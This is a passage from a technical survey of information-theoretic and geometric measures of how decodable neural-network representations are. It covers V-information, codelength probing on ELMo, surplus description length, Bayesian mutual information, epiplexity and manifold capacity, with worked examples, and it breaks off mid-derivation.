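*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses V-information to connect two ways of comparing representations. Two representations are functionally similar if they support the same predictions, and representationally similar if they encode the input in the same way.

A common test of functional similarity is stitching. Researchers take representation Z₁ from one network, train a small function s to convert it into the format of Z₂ from another, and feed the result to the second network's remaining layers, h₂. Let V contain h₂ applied to Z₂ and every available combination of s and h₂ applied to Z₁. The usable information that Z₂ adds to Z₁ is then

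I_V(Z₂→Y|Z₁) = max(0, lowest loss with stitching − loss of h₂ on Z₂)

The result can't be negative because a decoder given both representations can ignore Z₂. If the result is zero, Z₁ can replace Z₂ without increasing the loss. Functional similarity also requires that Z₂ can replace Z₁ without increasing the loss, which needs a second stitch.

To measure representational similarity, they predict Z₂ from Z₁ and calculate the share of variance explained, then do the reverse and keep the lower score. A linear map from B to A only has to drop the third entry, so it explains all the variance. A linear map from A to B can copy the first two entries but can't predict the third at all, so it explains two thirds. The similarity of A and B is therefore two thirds for linear maps and 1 for maps that can compute an exclusive-or.

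Almudévar and Ortega tested these ideas on 58 image-recognition models, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. Stitching often worked much better in one direction than the other. Pairs of representations that could reconstruct each other almost perfectly supported almost equally accurate predictions, but so did many pairs with low representational similarity. This can happen because two networks can keep the same information about the labels and differ in what else they keep.

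Almudévar and Ortega also compared their score with popular geometric measures of similarity. When they allowed only approximate rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, their score explained 94 percent of the variance in CKA and 91 percent in RSA, but only 65 percent in SVCCA. They conclude that CKA and RSA act as proxies for usable information with a particular V. They support this with a correlation rather than a proof, and they tested only fully connected image networks, not transformers.

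### Whether the choice of V is arbitrary

The main objection to V-information is that the measured amount of information depends on V, and the definition gives no reason to choose one family over another. The choice can even reverse the ranking of two representations. For logistic regression, representation A has no usable information, while a single noisy entry that matches Y 90 percent of the time has 0.53 bits. If the probe also receives products of entries, A has 1 bit and the noisy entry still has 0.53.

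The choice of decoder family can also have practical consequences. Some methods train a network to produce features from which a decoder can't recover a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. Xu and colleagues tested such features on three standard datasets. The kind of decoder used in training recovered little about the attribute, but other kinds usually recovered more. Someone who reported only the first result could wrongly conclude that the attribute was gone.

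Defenders of V-information reply that every probe belongs to some family, so it is better to state the family openly. Xu and colleagues call the explicit assumptions "a feature instead of a bug", and Almudévar and Ortega call the choice a "crucial design freedom". *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extends V-information to measure what a representation adds to a baseline. Hewitt and colleagues treat V as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property. For example, one earlier study proposed that distances between words in a sentence's grammatical tree match squared distances between their representations after a linear transformation. This proposal defines a family of decoders, and high V-information for that family would support the proposal. Hewitt and colleagues say the reasons for choosing V must come from outside the theory, and they deliberately do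 not name a correct V.

This reply works best when there is an actual reader to model. *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) uses V to represent a specified class of imperfect observers who have to classify an image. An engineer who plans to attach a linear classifier to a language model also has a good reason to choose linear decoders. Even then, V-information describes the best decoder in the family, which may not be the one in use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems with the same 1 bit of V-information, one of which is always right while the other is wrong half the time.

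A researcher may ask which layer makes grammar easiest to decode without having a particular reader in mind. Stating V then discloses the choice of decoder family but doesn't justify it. The researcher can report results for several families, and the choice matters less if they all rank the layers the same way. If the rankings differ, V-information can't be used to determine which one is right.

Comparisons between datasets need further care, even with the same V, because a probe's score can fall without the representation getting worse. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained transformers to combine the results of several studies and probed them for the total precision of the evidence. On a new distribution of data, the share of variance the probes explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the most that anyone could predict from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. After subtracting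 what simple inputs already predicted, Garg found that the probes recovered 78 percent of the available improvement on the original data and 82 percent on the new data.

### The amount of data a decoder needs

Another objection is that V-information does not measure how many examples it takes to find a good decoder, because the infimum is the loss of the best decoder in V, however hard it is to find. Suppose someone appends 4,000 random bits to representation B. Its V-information for logistic regression is still 1 bit, because the best decoder gives the random bits zero weight. But a probe trained on only 100 labelled examples could fit their labels using the random bits alone, so it might rely on them and do worse on new examples.

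Whitney and colleagues give an example in which this reverses a ranking. Each input has d bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of bits in a fixed but unknown subset are 1. One representation is the raw input, and the other is a copy of the label that is wrong 10 percent of the time. If V contains a decoder for every possible subset, the raw input has 1 bit of V-information about the label and the noisy copy has 0.53. But a learner needs roughly d examples to work out the subset, while the noisy copy is useful immediately. With d = 1,000 and 100 labelled examples, the noisy copy is the better choice.

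A similar reversal occurred with real images of handwritten digits. With 60 labelled examples, probes had a loss of 0.70 on features from a network trained to compress and reconstruct the digits, and 0.88 on features from a network trained on ordinary photographs. With 31,936 examples, the losses were 0.13 and 0.05, so the second network's features were better.

The estimation bound limits only the error in an estimate of V-information, and a representation can have high V-information but still be slow to learn from. Pimentel and Cotterell reject V-information as a measure for probing because it doesn't depend on the amount of data. They prove that, under certain conditions, their own measure approaches V-information as the amount of data grows without limit. Hewitt and colleagues accept that V-information doesn't measure how efficiently a probe learns, and regard it as a complement to codelength,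 which does. They add that codelength also requires choosing V, because someone must decide what kind of probe to train.

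## The view that decodability is the cost of learning the decoder

V-information measures a representation by the best decoder in a family, even if finding that decoder would take more labelled examples than anyone has. Other measures also count the difficulty of finding the decoder. On this view, a property is easy to decode if a probe can learn to predict it from few examples, or if a probe with a short description can predict it.

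The idea comes from the minimum description length principle, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. The principle treats the shortest description of a dataset as its best explanation (Grünwald and Roos, 2019, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*). A description has to include a rule and corrections for the rule's mistakes, so the shortest one balances simplicity against accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020) applied the principle to probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*.

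### Sending labels to someone who has the representations

Suppose Alice has a list of representations and the correct label for each, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With K possible labels and no probe, each label takes log₂ K bits. If Alice and Bob share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of q, that label takes −log₂ q bits. The total length of the message is then the probe's cross-entropy summed over all the examples.

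But Bob doesn't have the probe that Alice trained, so she has to convey it to him as well as the labels. If the probe had memorised every label, the labels would take almost no extra bits, but describing the probe could take as many bits as sending the labels directly. The codelength counts the bits needed for both the probe and the labels, and it is low only when a probe with a short description predicts the labels well. Voita and Titov calculate this length in two ways, without building a system to send the message.

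The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a distribution α over the weights θ. Training produces a second distribution, β, and the codelength is

L_var = KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|rᵢ)]

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe, and the second is the number needed to encode the labels. A weight takes few bits if the probe works well with only an approximate value for it. Suppose α is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A weight with a mean of 1 under β takes 3.3 bits if β has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 6.6 bits if β has a standard deviation of 0.01. Achille and colleagues' information in the weights has the same form, but it measures the weights of the network under study instead of the probe's.

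The online code avoids sending the weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and its training procedure.
2. Alice sends a small first block of labels without a model, at log₂ K bits each.
3. Both of them train the probe on all the labels sent so far. They follow the same procedure, so they end up with identical probes.
4. Alice uses that probe to send the next block. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label.

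If the blocks end at examples t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, the codelength is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations), for i = 1 to S − 1

where θᵢ are the weights learned from the first tᵢ examples. The sooner the probe learns, the fewer bits the later blocks need. This version works with an ordinary probe, which makes it easier to use. It also gives an indirect figure for the cost of the probe, which is the online codelength minus the cost of sending the same labels with the fully trained probe.

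### An online codelength worked out by hand

Two probes can reach the same accuracy at very different costs. In the exclusive-or example, representation A consists of the bits X₁ and X₂, and Y is 1 when they differ. Let representation C consist of Y alone. The probe is a table that counts how often each label has occurred with each representation. It gives label y the probability

(times y has occurred with this representation + 1) / (times this representation has occurred + 2)

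Alice sends 28 labels one at a time, and each of the four combinations of X₁ and X₂ occurs seven times. When a representation occurs for the first time, the table gives each label a probability of 1/2, so the label costs 1 bit. The second time, the correct label has a probability of 2/3 and costs 0.58 bits. The third time, it has a probability of 3/4 and costs 0.42 bits. These probabilities multiply to

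1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × m/(m + 1) = 1/(m + 1)

so the m labels that go with one representation cost log₂(m + 1) bits in total.

With A, four different representations occur seven times each, so the codelength is 4 × log₂ 8 = 12 bits. With C, two representations occur 14 times each, so the codelength is 2 × log₂ 15 ≈ 7.8 bits. Sending the labels without a model would take 28 bits.

Both probes end with 100 percent accuracy, and both representations have one bit of mutual information with Y. The codelengths differ because the probe has to learn four table entries for A and only two for C. If the representation identified one of 14 words, each occurring twice and always with the same label, the codelength would be 14 × log₂ 3 = 22.2 bits, because learning each word's label separately saves little on a small dataset.

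### Real and random tags on ELMo

Voita and Titov tried both codes on part-of-speech tagging and on Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word a random tag. The training data had 950,028 words and 45 tags, and the probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell below gives the result for real tags, then for random tags, with codelengths in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational codelength | Online codelength |
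|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 1, the probe's accuracy was less than six percentage points lower for random tags than for real ones, but the online codelength was more than five times as long. Real tags took about 0.1 bits per word to encode and random tags about 0.55, compared with 5.5 bits without a model. On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took 75 percent more bits to encode.

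The variational code also removed units that the probe didn't need. When probing layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in each of the probe's two hidden layers for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random tags. Hewitt and Liang had searched for a suitable probe size by hand, but training with the variational code set it automatically.

Voita and Titov repeated the test with ten probes that had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags with eight of the ten probes, but codelength was shorter for the real tags with all ten. Accuracy also ranked layers 1 and 2 differently depending on the random seed. With one seed the accuracies were 97.48 and 97.31 percent, and with another they were 97.38 and 97.48 percent. Codelength ranked layer 1 first for all five seeds.

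This is good evidence that codelength is less sensitive than accuracy to the details of the probe, but weaker evidence that codelength ranks layers correctly, since nobody knows the right order of layers 1 and 2 in advance. Telling real tags from random ones is also an easy test when their codelengths differ so much.

A harder test compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above layer 0 were random. On layer 1, accuracy at labelling phrases, such as noun phrases, was 86.4 percent for the trained network and 77.6 percent for the copy. The online codelengths were 570 kilobits for the trained network and 1,081 for the copy.

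On other tasks the two codes disagreed. For coreference (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing), the online code for layer 2 was shorter with the trained network than with the random one (55 kilobits against 65), but the variational code was longer (56.8 against 54.3). The codes also gave different best layers for recognising named entities and for classifying relations between words, though by small margins. The codes agree on the large differences, but not on all the small ones, although Voita and Titov emphasise the agreement.

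The online code can measure how easily labels can be predicted from any set of numbers, not only a layer's activations. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) applied it to explanations that score how much each word of a prompt influenced a model's answer. They measured how many bits per example a probe needed to predict, from the top few scores, whether the model had relied on the prompt or on its memory. They used codelength alongside mutual information because they considered mutual information prone to overfitting.

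### Putting the measures on one learning curve

Whitney and colleagues show how these measures are related by plotting a learning curve. Let L(n) be the expected loss on new examples of a probe trained on n labelled examples, averaged over the datasets of that size that one might have drawn. Each measure then corresponds to part of the curve:

| Measure | Where it appears on the curve | What it requires besides a probe |
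|---|---|---|
| Probe loss | Height of the curve at n | A dataset size n |
| Online codelength | Area under the curve up to n | A dataset size n |
| Mutual information | H(Y) minus the height that the curve approaches as n grows | A probe that can represent the true probabilities |
| Surplus description length | Area between the curve and a horizontal line at height ε | A target loss ε |
| ε sample complexity | Number of examples at which the curve first reaches ε | A target loss ε |

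Accuracy on a dataset of fixed size plays the same role as probe loss. If the probe belongs to a limited family V and training finds the best decoder in that family, the curve approaches the V-entropy instead, which gives V-information. One representation's curve can therefore be higher than another's for most of its length but end somewhat lower, and no single point on the curves shows both differences.

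### How more data can reverse a ranking

In the parity example from the previous section, Y is 1 if an odd number of bits in an unknown subset are 1. With 1,000 random bits, we can calculate when predicting Y from the raw input becomes more accurate than using the copy of Y that is wrong 10 percent of the time.

Suppose the learner on the raw input starts by treating all subsets as equally likely and rules out those that contradict the labels. When a new input can't be made by adding earlier inputs together (with 1 + 1 = 0), half of the remaining subsets give the label 0 and half give 1. Encoding the label then takes one bit, and learning it eliminates half of the subsets. When the new input is a sum of earlier ones, their labels determine its label, so encoding it takes no bits. At most 1,000 inputs can be independent in this sense, so encoding all the labels takes at most 1,000 bits. Random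 inputs are almost always independent until there are nearly 1,000 of them.

For the noisy copy, the learner simply predicts the label it sees. If the learner knows the error rate, every label costs 0.469 bits, however many examples there are. The approximate results are:

| Labelled examples | Accuracy, raw input | Accuracy, noisy copy | Codelength, raw input (bits) | Codelength, noisy copy (bits) |
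|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 90% | 100 | 47 |
| 900 | 50% | 90% | 900 | 422 |
| 1,100 | 100% | 90% | 1,000 | 516 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 90% | 1,000 | 938 |
| 3,000 | 100% | 90% | 1,000 | 1,407 |

Accuracy favours the raw input from about 1,000 examples, but codelength doesn't until about 2,130, because it still includes the bits used to encode the early examples. Between those two points, the measures give opposite rankings on the same data.

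The calculation also assumes a learner that is good at solving equations. Finzi and colleagues cite a proof that a learner needs exponentially many random examples to learn parity if its memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of bits. An ordinary neural probe might therefore do no better than chance on the raw input with any realistic amount of data, in which case the ranking would not reverse.

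### Fixing the target loss instead of the amount of data

Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a loss ε that counts as success and measuring the cost of reaching it. Surplus description length, or SDL, is

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(n) − ε), for n = 1, 2, 3, …

and ε sample complexity is

εSC = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

SDL is the number of extra bits Alice sends, compared with someone who had a probe with loss ε from the beginning. If the loss keeps falling as n grows, neither measure changes after the loss reaches ε, so collecting more data can't reverse the ranking.

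In the parity example, the raw input ranks higher when the target is 0.1 bits. Its SDL is about 900 bits and it needs roughly 1,000 examples, while the noisy copy's loss never falls below 0.469 bits, so both of its measures are infinite. When the target is 0.5 bits, the noisy copy ranks higher. It meets the target immediately and has an SDL of almost zero, while the raw input has an SDL of about 500 bits and still needs roughly 1,000 examples. The ranking no longer depends on the size of the dataset, but it does depend on the target ε.

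This is an improvement when someone knows what loss is good enough. Whitney and colleagues give the example of an object detector that has to be right in 80 percent of video frames. For research comparisons, they recommend benchmarks that fix the task, the training procedure for the probe, and ε. They suggest setting ε to the loss of a large model trained on the raw data, which guarantees that the target is achievable. When no practical requirement determines ε, researchers have to choose it, and how a network's layers rank may depend on their choice.

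The authors also define a version of SDL in which ε is H(Y|X), the lowest loss that any decoder could achieve from the raw input X. They describe this version as bounded, but Pimentel and Cotterell argue that it grows without limit as the dataset grows. Grünwald and Roos review a standard result that helps explain why. For regular statistical models with k adjustable parameters, learning the parameters from n examples adds about (k/2) log₂ n bits to the codelength. With 1,000 parameters, each doubling of the data adds about 500 bits.

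Neural networks fall outside the standard conditions for that result, but the hand calculation has the same problem. Although H(Y|A) is zero, the codelength for A is 4 × log₂(n/4 + 1), which grows without limit as n increases. Setting ε slightly above the lowest achievable loss solves this. If one subtracts 0.2 bits from the codelength of each label and counts negative results as zero, the surplus in the hand calculation stops growing at 6.4 bits for A and 3.2 bits for C.

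### Results on digits and parts of speech

Whitney and colleagues set ε to 0.1 nats in their experiment on handwritten digits, where more data reversed the ranking by probe loss. With 60 labelled examples, no probe reached this target, so SDL and ε sample complexity had only lower bounds. Codelength still ranked the representations, and the features from the network trained to reconstruct digits came first.

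Probes were trained on up to 31,936 examples. Those on features from the network trained on photographs reached the target after 3,395 examples, with an SDL of 261 nats. Those on raw pixels needed all 31,936 and had an SDL of 1,837 nats. Probes on features from the reconstruction network did not reach the target, so these features had a higher sample complexity than raw pixels. Their SDL was only known to be at least 1,705 nats, so the two could not be ranked by SDL.

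More data also changed the ranking of ELMo's layers. With 461 words, part-of-speech codelength was lowest on layer 0, at 885 nats, compared with 1,009 on layer 1 and 1,018 on layer 2. The final loss was slightly lower on layer 1 than on layer 0, so the two measures ranked these layers differently even at the same dataset size. With 474,838 words, layer 1 had the lowest codelength and layer 0 the highest.

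The probe on layer 1 reached the target at 237,967 words and the probe on layer 2 at 474,838, while the probe on layer 0 never reached it. The final losses on layers 1 and 2 were close, at 0.08 and 0.09 nats, but the SDL was 2,765 nats on layer 1 and 7,070 on layer 2. These figures are rough because the experiment trained probes at only a limited number of dataset sizes. They are also sensitive to the target. If ε had been 0.08 instead of 0.1, the probe on layer 2 would not have reached it, and the figures for that layer would have been only lower bounds.

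### Information for an agent with limited data

Pimentel and Cotterell start from an agent that has to learn instead of a message that someone has to send. The agent has a prior over its parameters θ, which says how plausible it finds each setting before seeing any data. It updates the prior by Bayes' rule on a dataset d_N of N labelled examples, then predicts new labels with and without the representation. Bayesian mutual information is the difference in loss:

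I_θ(R→Y | d_N) = H_θ(Y | d_N) − H_θ(Y | R, d_N)

Both terms are averages over the true distribution, so mistakes add to the agent's loss even when the agent is confident. The difference between the two terms is the loss at N examples of a baseline without the representation, minus the learning curve's value at N.

The table in the hand calculation behaves like such an agent. After eight examples, two for each combination of bits, the Bayesian mutual information is 0.58 bits for A and 0.74 for C. After 28 examples, the values are 0.83 and 0.91. Both approach one bit, but C does so faster.

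Bayesian mutual information can be negative, unlike Shannon's version. Suppose R and Y are independent fair coins, but the agent's prior assigns probability 2/3 to Y matching R. Without R, the agent's loss is 1 bit. With R, its loss is ½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3 = 1.085 bits, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits. Accidental patterns in a small dataset can mislead an agent in the same way. V-information can't be negative because it is defined by the best decoder in V, which can ignore R when R doesn't help, whereas a learner has to find out from data whether R helps.

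Processing can also increase Bayesian mutual information. In one of Pimentel and Cotterell's examples, a label depends on how far a count is above or below its long-run average, which the agent doesn't know. Subtracting the average first is reversible, so it leaves Shannon information unchanged, but the agent no longer has to estimate the average from the data. A trained network may help a probe in much the same way.

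As N grows, Bayesian mutual information converges to Shannon's mutual information if the prior allows the true distribution. Otherwise, it converges to V-information, where V contains every distribution that the prior allows. Both results require technical conditions, and it isn't clear that neural networks meet them, since many different settings of their weights give identical predictions.

### The curves for BERT and ALBERT

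Pimentel and Cotterell measured these curves in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, using 50 dataset sizes from a single example to the full dataset. They compared fastText with BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT, using a fixed random vector for each word as a baseline. Exact Bayesian updating was impractical, so they trained ordinary probes with a penalty on large weights. This method finds one plausible setting of the weights instead of averaging over all of them.

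For English parts of speech, probes extracted more information from ALBERT than from BERT or RoBERTa when data was plentiful. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT was about as informative as fastText. Information was much harder to extract from the random vectors, but with enough English data, probes extracted almost as much from them as from fastText. This is expected because both kinds of vector identify the word.

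On dependency labels, the curves were still rising when all the data had been used. With very few English examples, BERT and related models had negative Bayesian mutual information, while fastText's was positive. A researcher with so few labeled examples would therefore have predicted the labels better from fastText, or even from the overall frequency of each label, than from BERT. Pimentel and Cotterell explain that a probe with a weak prior overfits easily when a representation has many dimensions.

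They argue that their measure is preferable to codelength and SDL because it approaches a finite limit as the data grows. Codelength does too once it is divided by the number of examples. The limit of their measure is also of little use for comparing layers, because it is Shannon's mutual information, which is the same for every layer that keeps inputs distinct. Layers differ in how fast the curve rises, and reducing that to one number requires choosing N, which Whitney and colleagues wanted to avoid.

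### Whether epiplexity applies to a layer

Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity also separates the cost of a model from the cost of the data. Among all programs P that can evaluate and generate data X within a time limit T, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The length of P* is the epiplexity, S_T(X), and the second term for P* is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which measures what still looks random.

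Epiplexity has a conditional form, S_T(Y|X), which is the length of the best program for predicting Y from X. Replacing X with a layer's representations R gives S_T(Y|R), the length of the best decoder possible with a limited amount of computation. So epiplexity applies to a layer in principle, but Finzi and colleagues use it to compare datasets and do not rank the layers of a network.

In practice, they estimate it from a learning curve. If P_i is the model after i training steps, Z_i is the next training example and P_M is the final model, the estimate is

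Σ [log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)], for i = 0 to M − 1

This is the area between the curve and its final height, and is essentially Voita and Titov's indirect estimate of the number of bits needed to describe a probe. In the hand calculation it comes to 7.2 bits for A and 5.2 for C. Finzi and colleagues call this estimate a heuristic. A more rigorous one, which counts the bits needed to train a second model on examples generated by the first, usually gave values several times smaller but correlated well with it.

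An advantage over V-information is that the time limit covers finding the decoder as well as running it. But a low value on its own doesn't mean that a property is easy to decode. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a fixed rule, given the starting row. The starting row always determines the answer, but the models had very different success with three rules:

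- With rule 15, they learned quickly, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low.
- With rule 30, they made no progress. Epiplexity was low again, and time-bounded entropy was as high as possible.
- With rule 54, the loss fell slowly and the models learned a lot of structure, so epiplexity was high.

Low epiplexity can mean either that a property is trivial to decode or that it can't be decoded within the time bound. Telling these cases apart also requires the time-bounded entropy. The sum of the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy is a codelength.

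More computation can also reduce epiplexity. In another experiment with rule 54, models with limited computation had to learn many shortcuts for predicting the pattern. Above a certain compute budget, a model that worked through the intermediate steps suddenly did better, probably because it could apply the short rule directly. For a layer, the size of the best decoder would then depend on how much computation one allows.

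Finzi and colleagues look for training data with high epiplexity, because a model may be able to reuse the structure it learns on other tasks. But someone choosing a layer to decode from would usually prefer low epiplexity, provided that the probe predicts well. The main thing epiplexity adds to probing is an explicit limit on computation.

### How much still depends on the learner

All of these measures depend on how the probe learns. In the hand calculation, the table needed 12 bits to send the labels using A. A probe built to use only the exclusive-or would treat (0, 0) and (1, 1) as the same case, and likewise (0, 1) and (1, 0), and would need only 7.8 bits, the same as with C. A linear probe can't learn the rule, so it would need about 28 bits or more on average. Voita and Titov's ten probes all had at least one hidden layer, so their stable results don't rule out such differences.

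The codelengths also depend on the prior. If the table adds ½ to each count instead of 1, which corresponds to a prior that puts more weight on predictable labels, the codelengths fall to 9.0 bits for A and 5.5 for C. The order stays the same here, but a less balanced prior might change it.

Grünwald and Roos show that, for regular models, the choice among reasonable priors changes the codelength by at most a constant, which becomes negligible per example as the dataset grows. The extra codelength from learning the decoder also becomes negligible per example, so the average codelength per label approaches the V-entropy. The prior therefore matters most when data is scarce, which is also when these measures add the most to what V-information measures.

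The training procedure also affects the measurements. The scale of a representation changes how quickly gradient descent learns, so Whitney and colleagues rescaled each representation in their digit experiment to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Probes may also be badly overconfident after a few examples, which lengthens the online code for every early block. The size of the first block matters too. In Voita and Titov's part-of-speech experiment, the first block, which is encoded before the probe has learned anything, accounted for about 5 percent of layer 1's codelength.

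Whitney and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on the learning procedure and suggest combining several probes, for example by switching between them as the data grows. That would reduce the effect of one bad choice, but someone would still have to choose the set of probes. Like the choice of V, this choice is easiest to justify for an engineer who already knows which probe to train, how many labels they can get and what loss is acceptable, because they can read the answer to their practical question from the learning curve.

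## The view that decodability is a matter of geometry

Another approach is to examine the geometry of a layer's representations without training a decoder. If the representations of nouns form one compact cloud and those of verbs form another, with a wide gap between them, a linear decoder can easily tell them apart. DiCarlo and Cox's picture of tangled surfaces was already geometric, and later work quantified it.

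Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) point out in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a probe's accuracy depends on its regularisation, its optimiser, when training stops and how the researcher splits the data. A geometric measure can avoid these choices. It can also cover many properties at once, whereas probing needs a new probe for each one. And it may show whether a property became easier to decode because the clouds of points shrank or because they moved apart, which accuracy alone doesn't show.

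### How many groups a linear boundary can separate

The best-developed measure of this kind is manifold capacity, from Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*. A manifold here is the group of all representations of one thing, such as a dog seen from every angle or a word in every sentence that contains it. The definition works as follows:

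1. Take P groups of points in a space with N dimensions.
2. Give each group a random label, +1 or −1, which all its points share.
3. Check whether a flat boundary through the origin can put every +1 group on one side and every −1 group on the other.
4. Increase P until this stops working. The capacity α is the value of P/N at which it stops.

The change is abrupt when P and N are large. For single points, an older counting result gives a capacity of 2. Of the 2ᴾ ways to label P points in general position, a boundary through the origin can produce

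2 Σ (P − 1 choose k), for k = 0 to N − 1

With four points in two dimensions, this gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings. The share is exactly half whenever P = 2N.

Groups that take up space are harder to separate. In the extreme case, each group fills an entire flat subspace with D dimensions, and the capacity falls to 2/(1 + 2D). Real groups lie somewhere between a point and a subspace, and Chung and colleagues show that two numbers largely determine their capacity. One is the radius R, measured relative to the distance between the group's centre and the origin. The other is the dimension D, roughly the number of directions in which the group spreads. If D is about 5 or more,

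α ≈ α₀(R√D / √(1 + R²)), where 1/α₀(κ) = ∫ (κ − t)² φ(t) dt, from t = −∞ to κ

Here φ is the standard normal density, and α₀(κ) is the capacity for single points when the boundary has to stay at least κ away from each of them. A group therefore behaves much like a single point that needs a clearance of about R√D. Some values from these formulas are:

| Radius | Dimension | Separable groups per 1,000 dimensions |
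|---|---|---|
| 0 (single points) | – | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 960 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 530 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 520 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 210 |
| 1 | 25 | 74 |
| Unlimited | 25 | 39 |

At a radius of 0.2 and a dimension of 100, halving the radius improves decodability about as much as cutting the dimension to a quarter.

R and D differ from the usual measures of spread because they depend on "anchor points", the points that determine where the boundary can go. For example, a small ellipsoid with ten long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long has an effective dimension of about 14, because the short axes hardly matter. As the ellipsoid grows, its effective dimension rises towards 200.

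The original theory assumes that the groups point in random directions. *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (2022) extends it to groups whose centres or directions of spread are correlated. For spherical groups, correlated centres have the same effect as moving the groups closer together, and correlated directions of spread have the same effect as shrinking them.

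### Capacity in language models

*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou, Le et al., 2020) measured capacity in BERT and four other language models. The groups included 80 common words and 33 parts of speech, with 50 occurrences of each. In BERT, capacity for both words and parts of speech rose with depth when the word was masked and BERT had to predict it, but fell when BERT could see the word. The input layer already separates visible words well, and later layers mix in information from the rest of the sentence.

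The second result seems to conflict with earlier probing studies, in which part-of-speech accuracy rose with depth. Mamou and colleagues found that the trend depends on the amount of training data. Linear classifiers trained on 80 percent of the data did better on later layers, while those trained on 10 percent did worse. They argue that the groups become more tangled overall, but the different uses of a single word move apart, which helps a probe with enough data. Consistent with this, capacity rose with depth when they used only words that occur as at least three parts of speech.

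Unlike mutual information, capacity can also show that training made groups easier to separate, because in untrained networks it stays close to its lower bound, the value for points with no group structure.

In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) used capacity to find out why some prompts fail. They asked a language model to sort sentences into five emotions after showing it five worked examples. Accuracy ranged from below 10 percent to about 60 percent depending on the examples, but the capacity of the final layer barely changed, meaning the categories were about equally separable after good and bad prompts. They conclude that the failures came mostly from a mismatch between the representation and the model's own output weights.

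### Shrinking one direction

Geometry can distinguish representations that score the same on a measure with no limit on the decoder. Let r₁ and r₂ be independent, each equally likely to be −1 or 1, and let Y equal r₂. One layer stores (r₁, r₂) and another stores (r₁, 0.1r₂). Both have one bit of mutual information with Y, and an unrestricted linear probe can decode Y perfectly from either, since it can multiply 0.1r₂ by ten.

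Ridge regression penalises large weights. It minimises the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. If the layer stores r₂ multiplied by s, the best weight on that entry is s/(s² + λ), so the prediction is

s² / (s² + λ) × Y

With λ = 0.1, the prediction is 0.91Y for the first layer and 0.09Y for the second. The squared error rises from 0.008 to 0.83, close to the error of 1 that comes from always predicting zero. The sign of the prediction is still correct, so accuracy differs between the layers only if something disturbs the output. Adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the output gives an accuracy of 97 percent for the first layer and 57 percent for the second.

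Capacity registers the change too. Chun and colleagues use a version for one chosen property with two labels. They reverse the sign of every point in one class and take the cone that the resulting points span. If Π(t) is the closest point in the cone to a random normal vector t, then

N* = average of ‖Π(t)‖², and α = 2/N*

N* is roughly the number of randomly chosen dimensions needed to separate the classes. In two dimensions, it equals ½ plus the cone's angle divided by 180 degrees. For Y, the angle is 90 degrees in the first layer and about 169 degrees in the second, so the capacity falls from 2 to 1.39. The capacity for r₁ rises from 2 to about 3.5, although r₁ itself has not changed, because there is less interfering variation in the other direction.

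Chun and colleagues found that probe accuracy and capacity also diverged in Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, a language model that writes out its steps. The model solved 256 nested true-or-false expressions one operation at a time. The capacity for each intermediate result peaked just before the model wrote it, then fell almost to the level expected by chance, while probes trained on the same representations stayed above 90 percent accuracy for the next two steps. Capacity rose again, less sharply, when a later step needed the result.

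They interpret high probe accuracy as a sign that the model has retained the information, and high capacity as a sign that the information is ready for use. The two-dimensional example shows that a gap between the two is possible. Shrinking is only one possible cause, and they suspect that the model instead rotates old results into other directions. Their calculation uses no separate test data, which removes one arbitrary choice but means that the capacity describes those 256 examples and doesn't show whether the same boundary would work on new ones.

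### What CKA and CCA average over

Other geometric measures compare two representations of the same inputs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely the similarities between pairs of inputs in one representation match those in the other. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weighted sums of one representation that correlate with weighted sums of the other. Harvey and colleagues prove that both measure how well the best linear readouts agree, even though neither is defined using a decoder.

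Let R be a table with one row for each of M inputs, centred so that every column has a mean of zero, and let z be a list of M values to predict. The best weights w maximise

(1/M) zᵀRw − ½ wᵀ(aC + bI)w

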